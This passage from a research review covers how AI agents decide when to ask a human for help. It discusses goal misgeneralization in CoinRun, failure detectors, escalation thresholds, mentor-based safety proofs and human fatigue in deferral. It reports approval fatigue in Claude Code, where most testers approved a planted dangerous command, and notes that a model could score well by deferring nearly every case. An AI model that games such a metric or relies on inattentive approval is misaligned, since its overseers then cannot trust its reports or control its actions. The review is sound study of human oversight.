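No method led in more than 3 of the 19 sets. The uncertainty measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 sets, but Deep SVDD did better in the CoinRun study. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple uncertainty measures are enough when a shift mainly affects how the agent behaves rather than how its surroundings look.

A few combinations did nearly as well as the comparison policies. In a maze with lava, for example, an agent can be confident on most squares and unsure at the edge of the lava, so its uncertainty is highest where help matters. The robot tasks were much harder. In the box-packing task, the best ordinary method scored 0.73, while the worst comparison policy scored 0.83. The gaps in the other four robot tasks were larger, about 21% to 40%.

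Even a perfect choice among the candidate policies changed the results little, while the comparison policies did much better in 10 of the 19 sets. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the candidates are too simple, since most ask for help whenever a single number crosses a threshold. Future methods should therefore search a wider range of policies.

The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the comparison policies had also practiced on the test tasks. A complex policy trained only on the old tasks might learn habits that fail on the new ones, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

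### Learning from failures on several tasks

A detector that reads an agent's internal features can be more useful on new tasks if it has learned from failures on several old ones. *SAFE* (2025) shows this for robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. Such models succeed on 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of unfamiliar ones. *SAFE* trains a small network, the detector, on the model's internal features from successful and failed attempts. The detector predicts whether the current attempt will fail, so the robot can stop or ask for help. In one group of ten tasks, *SAFE* trained the detector on seven and tested it on the other three.

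The scores below are averages over several robot models. A score is the chance that a detector rates a random failed attempt as riskier than a random successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing:

| Signal | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's outputs (best of four measures) | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Novelty, judged by a trained network | 74.6 | 66.0 |
| Distance from the features seen in training (best version) | 81.3 | 73.9 |
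| *SAFE* | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The model's output probabilities were close to useless on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Measures of novelty did well on familiar tasks but lost 7 to 9 points on unfamiliar ones, probably because even successful attempts at a new task are novel. *SAFE* lost about 3 points on average, though with one robot model its score fell from 90 to 80.

These results seem to contradict the CoinRun study, but the conditions differed. The robot models are far larger and had trained on many more kinds of task, so they were more likely to represent objects that matter only sometimes. The detector also learned from real failures, whereas Trinh and colleagues used only data from levels the agent had mastered. It isn't clear which difference matters more. The unfamiliar tasks were also fairly similar to the familiar ones, and the detector's alarm threshold was set on familiar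 tasks, so its false alarm rate on new ones isn't guaranteed.

Output probabilities may be more useful when a detector tracks them over time. *INSIGHT* (2025) trained classifiers to decide when a robot should ask for help and found that the sequence of uncertainties was a far better guide than a single overall score. Imprecise training labels, which are easy to produce, gave competitive results when the training and test conditions matched.

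### Language-model agents on new kinds of task

Several studies from 2026 test whether language-model agents still ask well on a new kind of task. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had models predict a human's decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. Suppose passing on a case costs 1 and a wrong action costs R. An agent that is right with probability p loses (1 − p)R on average by acting, so it should pass on the case when

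p < 1 − 1/R.

If a mistake is four times as bad as an unnecessary request for help, an agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. Without special training, the eight models tested had very different thresholds. Two usually acted even when they were only about 55% likely to be right, while several usually handed the case to a human even at 90%.

The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write out this calculation. Each case included a statement of how reliable a prediction would be, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The training cases covered hotel bookings, loans and online comments. On a fourth kind of case, choosing which of two films a person would prefer, the model made the right decision 100% of the time.

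Without the statement of reliability, the model made up its own figures and its accuracy fell to about 84%. It could apply the rule to a new subject, but it still needed to be told how likely it was to be right. Even 84% may overstate how well it judged when to ask for help. Training used values of R up to 50, and when R is 8 or more the threshold is at least 87.5%, well above the 75–80% average accuracy of the models in the study. If the test used the same values, a model could score well by handing nearly every case to a human.

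Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions in retail tasks and tested it on airline tasks. Besides the comparison described earlier, they paired the trained questioner with four other customer-service agents. It raised the success rate on airline tasks for all five agents, by 2 to 12 percentage points, and the average rose from 24.5% to 29.9%. An untrained questioner several times its size lowered the average slightly. The gains across all five agents are encouraging, but every agent faced the same 50 tasks, so a gain of 2 points is one extra task. Questions also had little room to help the original agent, which succeeded on only 16% of airline tasks even when it had the customer's full goal from the start.

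Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*. They trained a model to ask search questions that uncover the evidence needed for a quiz answer, then used it in customer service without further training. The quiz training more than doubled the number of retail tasks completed. But the model can direct many of its questions to the store's records rather than the customer. In one example, a customer wants different boots but doesn't know the order number. The untrained agent asks for the customer's email and order number sixteen times, while the trained one finds the account from a name and ZIP code. The model mainly carries over skill at finding information, which reduces its need to ask a person. Levy and colleagues also found that it learned what to ask more readily than when to stop.

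Other evidence of transfer is weaker. In Scale Labs' HiL-Bench training run, practice on coding tasks helped with database tasks and vice versa, but the helper and the style of gap stayed the same. Li and colleagues say that CIGAsk transfers between sets of questions because the same training recipe works on each set; they don't mean that a model trained on one set asks well on another. In *PACT*, the household assistant trained on labeled examples of when to ask varied substantially in how often it asked across people and homes.

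Even the strongest current models ask only slightly more often when a task is harder for them. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that required taking actions, the agents asked questions 31% of the time when they failed the original version of the task and 26% when they passed it. On tasks that required finding information, the figures were 7.5% and 2.9%. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

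### Choosing the training tasks

The simplest remedy is to include the change in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it, and doing so in more levels helped further. CoinRun's levels already varied in terrain and monsters, but the agent could always get the coin by moving right. A little variation of the right kind isn't always enough. In a maze where the goal was always near the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the researchers varied the goal's position over quite a large area.

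An agent can score well in training without learning to handle rare tasks, because they contribute little to the average reward. If the coin is out of place in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs right and misses every moved coin still averages 9.9 points out of 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead selects training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. The agent's regret is 10 on every level with a moved coin, so training would concentrate on those levels. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes the average reward but not when it approximately minimizes the worst regret. In simulated grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random variation of the levels, but they did not always find the ideal policy.

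Both remedies teach the agent to handle the change alone. An agent that has practiced with moved coins can fetch them without asking. Asking is most valuable for changes that the designer did not think to include, so a test of asking should leave an entire kind of change out of training and compare the agent with one that asks at random equally often. The cautious agents, which trained only on digits and asked for help with pictures of clothing, passed a test of this kind. However, a picture of a shirt differs from a digit almost everywhere, while a moved coin changes only a few pixels.

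Training agents on the change they will face can also fail to help. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with simulated users, then tested them with each sentence of the users' replies having a 40% chance of being lost before it reached the agent. On retail tasks, an agent trained with complete replies succeeded 41.2% of the time, and one trained with 40% of sentences missing succeeded 39.2% of the time. On booking tasks, the success rates were 74.6% and 74.8%. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a lost sentence but barely changed their success rate.

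Bao and colleagues think the agents failed to keep track of what was missing, and that ordinary training helped little because it gives every turn the same credit. In their method, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. Training then compares turns taken at the same point in different attempts. With a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised success on booking tasks with missing sentences from 72.0% to 76.8%. Three runs of a single configuration in the same study differed by as much as 6.1 points, so the 4.8-point improvement needs to be replicated.

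## What can be proved about learning safely with a helper

Researchers have also tried to prove that an agent with a helper can learn in an unfamiliar environment without doing irreparable harm. An agent without a helper can't guarantee this, because of what theorists call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons it has never tried. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and nothing shows which is which. The agent gets only one try, so it can't learn from a mistake. If it presses the left button with probability q, it succeeds with probability q when the left button is the good one and 1 − q when the right one is. One of these numbers is at most a half, so no method can guarantee more than a 50% chance of success.

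*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) describes this example, and Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar pair of environments. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone regularly resets it. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for resets eventually enter every trap they encounter.

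Another way to avoid the problem is to judge an agent only by what it can still achieve. By that standard, an agent in Hell is optimal, since no action would earn it more. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are certain to become optimal in this sense in any environment a program could simulate. They prove that, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent explores so much that every event it could cause will either happen or become impossible for it to cause. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or too limited to destroy itself.

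### Regret and the mentor

In this work the helper is usually called a "mentor". When the agent asks, the mentor shows what it would do, and the agent does the same. The agent's regret is the total reward the mentor would earn over T steps minus the total the agent earns from the same starting point. If the mentor would press the good button and the agent presses the bad one, the regret is about T.

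The aim is for both the regret and the number of requests to grow more slowly than T. The average loss per step and the request rate then both fall toward zero. For example, an agent that makes √T requests asks on 0.1% of a million steps but on only 0.003% of a billion. Either goal is easy alone, since an agent can eliminate regret by always asking or requests by never asking.

### A chance of catastrophe at every step

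Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first consider an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. Let μₜ be the chance that the agent's action at step t avoids catastrophe, if none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding it throughout is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each 99.9% safe, has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This chance is the product of the safety probabilities of all T actions, and regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Total regret should approach zero as T grows, which is much stricter than requiring a small average regret per action. The designer can achieve this by setting the agent's caution according to T, so that an agent with a longer run is more careful from the start.

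The agent never observes these chances. A robot that heats a bowl without starting a fire doesn't learn whether the risk was zero or 5%. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to a new situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe each situation x by n numbers, which make it a point in n-dimensional space. They then assume "local generalization":

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

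where m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x and L is a constant. Suppose the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two. If L is 0.2 and the distance is 0.1, the difference is at most 2 percentage points. The agent doesn't need to know L.

### Why asking rarely can fail

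Local generalization alone does not guarantee safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose total requests for help grow more slowly than T, the number of time steps, will almost certainly cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough, even if the mentor never would.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Because both actions are safe at the boundaries, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without breaking local generalization. The helper's answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

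Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent makes 1,000 requests in a million steps. It learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. For longer runs, the proof increases the number of sections faster than the number of requests but more slowly than T, so this chance approaches zero.

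### When asking rarely is enough

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behavior follows a fairly simple rule. The positive result assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class allows every possible combination of answers. Suppose the mentor microwaves any bowl below a certain size, but the agent doesn't know the size. Some rules of this kind allow a given bowl and others forbid it, but no rule allows the larger of two bowls and forbids the smaller, so the VC dimension is 1. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

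If the VC dimension is finite, the result also requires that situations are not too concentrated. For some constant σ, no set of situations may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all were equally likely. With σ = 0.1, a set containing 1% of the possible situations can come up at most 10% of the time.

If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class instead needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner even when the learner sees the right answer after every guess. Under either condition, the situations can change in response to the agent's actions, whereas KnowNo's guarantee requires new tasks to come from the same distribution as its samples.

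The algorithm combines a default learner with a check for unfamiliar situations. The default learner, a version of the standard Hedge algorithm, gives each candidate policy a weight. It usually picks a policy at random according to the weights and proposes that policy's action. It also asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently.

Before taking a proposed action, the agent searches the unfamiliar situations it has already asked about for the nearest one in which the mentor took the same action. If the distance to that situation exceeds a threshold, the agent asks for help. A nearby situation in which the mentor did something else is no evidence that the proposed action is safe.

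The default learner limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check limits the extra risk of each mistake to L times the threshold. The regret is at most the product of these two limits. A lower threshold makes each mistake less dangerous but leads to more requests for help. If one number describes each situation and the agent runs for a million steps, the bounds are about 100,000 requests and an extra 1% chance of catastrophe, ignoring constants and logarithms.

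Plaut, Zhu and Russell also give an algorithm for the one-dimensional case whose bounds have no hidden constants. It divides the range into intervals, asks once in each, and splits any interval that it has used many times. For the bowl-size rule, with sizes between 0 and 1 and L = 1, the algorithm can keep its chance of catastrophe over a million steps within 1 percentage point of the mentor's with at most 100,000 requests. This holds even if an adversary chooses the bowls.

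### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment where nobody resets it and it may be unable to return to places it has left. Their proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

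1. They start with a learner that sees the right answer after every step. To reduce the number of answers it needs, they have it ask at random moments and learn only from those.
2. They add the check for unfamiliar situations, which turns this learner into one that avoids catastrophe.
3. They prove that any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm.

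The third step is surprising because avoiding catastrophe in one environment doesn't generally earn much reward. It works because the agent never observes the chances of catastrophe, so it behaves the same way whatever they are. The guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof can define catastrophe as failing to reach any chosen group of states, which shows that the agent is nearly as likely as the mentor to be in that group at any given time. Because the agent also usually acts as the mentor would, it earns nearly the same reward at each step. Over T steps, its total loss is roughly T times its regret in the catastrophe problem.

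This solves the Heaven or Hell problem if the mentor knows the right button. At the first step, the agent has not asked about anything yet, so every action is unfamiliar and it asks the mentor.

### How quickly the agent becomes independent

In the final theorem, the bounds on regret and on the number of requests both grow as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of dimensions. Both bounds are also larger for more complex policy classes. The regret bound is multiplied by L and includes the logarithm of T, while the bound on requests grows with the distance between the most dissimilar situations the agent meets.

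Ignoring these factors, for one dimension and a million steps, the agent asks at about 31,600 random moments. The default learner then makes about 1,000,000/31,600 ≈ 32 mistakes. The threshold for an unfamiliar situation is 0.001, so the regret in the catastrophe problem is about 32 × 0.001 = 0.032. Multiplying this by a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000. The check for unfamiliar situations adds about 1,000 requests, so almost all the requests come at random moments.

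The table gives the bound on requests, again ignoring constants:

| Dimensions | Exponent | In a million steps | In a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 (3.2%) | 5.6 million (0.6%) |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 (10%) | 32 million (3.2%) |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 (32%) | 178 million (18%) |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 (53%) | 390 million (39%) |

With ten dimensions, the bound on how often the agent needs help doesn't fall to 10% of steps until the agent has taken 10²² steps. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the theorem is almost no use for estimating how often a robot that works from raw images would need help. The regret bound is weaker still, because its logarithmic factor is about 14 at a million steps.

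These are upper limits, and an agent might need far less help in practice. The exponent reflects the number of requests needed to cover an n-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier result for environments where every mistake is recoverable has the same exponent, so irreversible mistakes don't explain why it is so high. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples before it starts, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

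### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The mentor must follow one fixed policy and always give the same answer in the same situation. It doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, it has a 63% chance of causing one within a million steps, and an agent that did just as badly would have no regret. If the mentor is inconsistent, a single wrong answer can also make the same mistake look safe in nearby situations, because the agent uses each answer to judge them.

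Other theory allows inaccurate helpers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that pays for an expert's prediction and then corrects it. For example, a weather model that always forecasts too high is still useful once the learner knows by how much. Under the paper's assumptions, regret grows only slightly faster than √T. But in this setting the learner sees the true outcome after every round, and asking doesn't affect that outcome. An agent deciding whether to press a possibly fatal button can't learn from repeated outcomes in this way.

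The agent must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. A small class may leave out what a real person would do, while a large one slows learning. Computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm from the first paper approximates the class with a finite list of policies and updates a weight for each one. With one-dimensional situations, a VC dimension of 2 and a million steps, the bound on the length of this list is about 170 billion. Plaut and colleagues say their own algorithm isn't ready for practical use either.

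The assumption about distance is probably the hardest to meet. A metal bowl and a plastic one may look nearly identical in a photograph, but the mentor's advice about the plastic bowl would be disastrous for the metal one. Local generalization then holds only if L is enormous or the distance takes the material into account. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's internal features seemed not to represent the coin, so a distance based on them would be almost zero between a training level and the same level with the coin moved.

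Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer rises sharply once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. They argue that a good description of the X-rays would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description. This makes the task easier, but the agent must still know which small differences matter, and that is often what it needs to ask about. The researchers compare the requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

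Some assumption like local generalization is necessary. In another proof, Plaut, Zhu and Russell drop it and hide one small section where the mentor acts differently and a single wrong action is fatal. With 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests for help, the agent has at most a 10% chance of asking about the right section. In a million steps, it will enter that section about 100 times. The agent is therefore likely to fail, even though the mentor's rule is simple, with a VC dimension of 2.

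### Bayesian agents with a mentor

Earlier work relied on Bayesian agents, which assign probabilities to many possible worlds and revise them after each observation. Kosoy considers an agent with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its mentor. From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for it. The agent lets the mentor decide if at least one hypothesis it hasn't ruled out implies that the mentor would never take the action the agent is considering.

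Kosoy assumes that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The agent can then approach the best possible reward, even if the mentor usually earns much less. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will match the mentor. If the agent plans about a million steps ahead, Kosoy's bounds are roughly 32 requests and a regret of 32,000, ignoring constants. However, the bounds grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, both are about 1,000 times larger, and the regret bound exceeds all the reward available. The environment must also have a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one of them.

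*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more complicated environments. The agent considers the most probable models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It asks the mentor for help if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, or if a randomly drawn pair of models, one of the world and one of the mentor, suggests that the mentor could earn much more.

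Proofs show that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. They also show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, though the mentor might. The designers don't have to list the events they fear. For any such event, the agent can consider a world like the real one except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. No past observation can rule this world out, so a pessimistic enough agent always takes it into account. This argument works for any event that a program can detect within set limits on time and memory.

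Mentee, an agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, also leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from the answer, and it too eventually matches its mentor while asking less and less often. But in general, no computer could run either agent exactly. The proofs also cover only behavior in the limit, so they don't show how many requests either agent would need in a million steps.

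## When the helper is a real person

The proofs assume a consistent mentor, and most training uses a simulated helper that replies at once, but a person may be slow, busy, tired or wrong. Under the rule for asking, the agent asks when h − p > c/a, where p is its chance of success without help. A slow reply raises c, the loss from asking, because the agent stands idle or the situation changes while it waits. A busy person lowers a, the chance of an answer, and a tired or mistaken one lowers h, the chance of success with help.

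For example, if a robot's chance of succeeding alone, p, is 70% and c is 0.15, it should ask an alert person who would raise that chance to 95%, but not a tired one who would raise it only to 80%. The robot therefore has to estimate how much the person would help right now.

### Predicting whether help will work

Jiang and colleagues trained a policy that decides at each moment whether to alert the remote operator of a robot exploring unfamiliar ground. If the robot gets stuck or keeps covering the same area, the operator can place a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to drive to. The policy learned from 134 recorded episodes of exploration in a simulator, with both real and simulated interventions, so training it did not require interrupting anyone.

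A single network estimates the value of alerting and of carrying on. It also predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention, which correspond roughly to p and h. These two predictions affect the decision to alert only indirectly, because learning to make them shapes internal features that the value estimates also use.

The reward depends on what happens after each decision:

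| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot explores new ground | +1 |
| The robot explores nothing new | −1 |
| Alert, the operator intervenes, and progress follows | 6 to 11 |
| Alert, the operator intervenes, and no progress follows | −1 |
| Alert, nobody intervenes, and the robot makes progress anyway | −1 |
| Alert, nobody intervenes, and the robot stays stuck | +1 |

The exact reward for a successful intervention is

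1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the increase in explored area. If the area is in square meters, a gain of 0.1 earns about 6.2 and a gain of 3 earns about 10.5.

This formula rewards alerts followed by progress, whether or not the help caused it. A robot that was about to free itself gets at least 6 if it alerts the operator just before, compared with 1 for ordinary progress. The formula also has no penalty for using the operator's time when an intervention succeeds. A better reward would subtract the progress the robot would have made alone, but a recording doesn't show what would have happened without the help.

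Jiang and colleagues picked 40 robot states at random and replayed each one in a simulator with and without an intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square meters more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0), so its progress after interventions was not just the robot recovering by itself. Because the states were random, this result doesn't show that the policy picks the moments when help adds most.

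For the main simulation, the researchers built models of novice and expert operators from the waypoints that 27 people had placed in an earlier study. They ran each alert method 50 times with each kind of operator. The simplest method was a fixed threshold, which triggers an alert when the robot moves less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explores nothing new for 10 seconds. Another used only the two predictions, with a fixed cut-off for each:

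| Alert method | Area with experts (m²) | Area with novices (m²) | Recovery time with experts | Recovery time with novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 199.0 | 189.7 | 70.5 s | 100.6 s |
| Two predictions with cut-offs | 218.6 | 205.4 | 43.8 s | 63.5 s |
| Learned policy without the predictions | 220.2 | 198.6 | 40.4 s | 45.7 s |
| Full learned policy | 232.0 | 217.0 | 29.1 s | 41.2 s |

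Simulated novices explored more with the full policy than simulated experts did with the fixed threshold, so in these tests good timing made up for a less skilled helper. With novices, nearly all the benefit of the two predictions came from predicting the robot's own progress, since a version with only that prediction reached 215.9 square meters.

### A trial with 20 people

Jiang and colleagues then asked 20 people to supervise Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as it explored an outdoor site. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed threshold and one with the learned policy. The researchers also had participants check the labels of objects the robot had detected, to keep them busy.

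| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed threshold | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Reported trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

These averages imply that the learned policy mostly removed unsuccessful alerts, which fell from about nine per session to four, while successful ones fell only from about eight to seven. Workload was significantly lower with the learned policy than in both other conditions. Recovery was slightly faster than with the threshold (11.0 seconds against 14.0), but that difference could be due to chance.

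Trust did not differ significantly between the conditions, and people rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that threshold alerts are easy to understand because they come when the robot has visibly stopped. A policy that asks at better moments may seem less predictable to the person responding.

Participants said alerts helped most when the labeling task had their attention. The policy had no direct information about that task, so it learned when help tends to work but not when a particular person is free. The trial was small, used mostly novices and covered one kind of task. It compared the policy only with the fixed threshold, which was the weakest method in simulation. Simulated operators always answered immediately, so the policy had little chance to learn how to handle late replies.

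### Errors that correct themselves

Software agents also recover from many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded attempts at desktop and web tasks and found 1,403 errors. The agents corrected 725 of them without outside help (54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks). In one case, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the search form. It noticed on the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later.

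When agents corrected their own errors, the median correction took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though the slowest took 78. An agent that asked for help at every error would therefore make many needless requests. If it first waited two steps, it could avoid at least a quarter of its requests on desktop tasks, since about half of self-corrections happen by then. Waiting makes sense only if the mistake does no lasting harm in the meantime.

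How long an agent should wait before asking for help also depends on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors in desktop tasks, Kimi K2.5 corrected 60.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%. The gap between the two Claude models was about as large on tasks where all three models made errors. A rule that suits an older model will probably make a newer one ask too often.

After an agent had corrected one error, it corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked. Another explanation is that the agent could already fix that type of error, so the comparison doesn't prove that it learned anything.

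Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they corrected every error, but only 18.0% when they corrected some, about the same as the 20.6% they completed when they corrected none. A person's help is therefore most likely to matter for the errors an agent won't fix by itself.

Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, that uses the task and up to five recent steps to detect those errors as they happen. Across the three models, it flagged 59–75% of the errors that the agent failed to correct, and about 70% of its flags were right. But the researchers did not test any interventions, and an error that an agent can't fix may also be hard for a person. ReCoF estimates how well the agent will do alone, while the exploring robot's alert policy also learns from how well past help worked.

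### Handing cases to a person who tires

In learning to defer, a classifier handles some cases, such as medical images, and passes the rest to a person. A component called the gate chooses who answers. Standard training minimizes the average of

g × (1 if the classifier is wrong) + (1 − g) × (1 if the person is wrong),

where g is the probability that the gate gives the case to the classifier. The best gate sends each case to whoever is more likely to be right, which is the basic rule for asking with c = 0. The person's answer is final, so the classifier doesn't have to use it to complete a task.

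This method usually treats the person's accuracy as constant. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) make it depend on how many cases the person has already handled. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. With one of their sample settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches nearly 100% after 10 cases, and falls to 85% after 75 and about 72% after 100.

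If each case passed to the person makes their later answers less accurate, deferring has a downside even when the designer sets no penalty for it. Suppose the classifier is 85% likely to be right about a case and the person is 95% likely. A standard gate would defer, gaining 0.10 expected correct answers. But if the extra case lowers the person's accuracy by one percentage point on each of their next 20 cases, deferring loses 0.20 expected correct answers later, so the classifier should keep this case and save the person for harder ones.

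The method, FALCON, learns this trade-off through reinforcement learning. The policy's inputs are the current case and the person's workload so far, and it earns a reward for every correct answer, whether the AI or the person gives it. The designer sets a lower and an upper limit on the average share of cases that go to the person. During training, a penalty for deferring to the person rises when the share is above the upper limit, and a penalty for not deferring rises when it is below the lower limit.

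Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The scores summarize accuracy across different divisions of the work, from all cases going to the person to all going to the classifier. Each method had trained on the fatigue pattern it faced in the test:

| How quickly the person tires | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
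| Hardly at all | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| At a normal rate | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON's advantage was small when the person hardly tired and grew to 5 points when the person tired rapidly. It also kept an advantage when trained on a broad range of fatigue patterns instead of the one in the test.

All the people in these tests were simulated. Their chance of a mistake depended on their workload but not on the difficulty of the case. Real people probably struggle with many of the same images as the classifier, which would reduce the benefit of deferring. The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring and gives the person no chance to recover during a session. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a fatigue curve from a study of mammogram readings, in which a radiologist's correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON did best in this test too, but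 the person's answers were still simulated.

### Fatigue in people who approve an agent's actions

Anthropic has measured a similar decline among users of Claude Code, its coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

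Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also using the results to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

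In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Still, the difference suggests they give more thought to an occasional substantial question than to a stream of small ones.

An agent that chooses when to ask faces the same problem as one whose permission requests follow fixed rules. If every needless question makes the next answer less reliable, the agent should take its earlier questions into account, as FALCON does with workload. Limiting questions reduces the demands on a user's attention, and in that case it might also improve the answers.

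### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 500,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. An agent that recognizes hard tasks should produce this pattern, but the data don't show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments. Anthropic warns that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect how often the agent asks.

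The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups. If the groups are accurate, training tasks with planted gaps mainly prepare an agent for a small part of what it asks about in practice. Users' interruptions may also reveal questions the agent should have asked, since 32% of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections.

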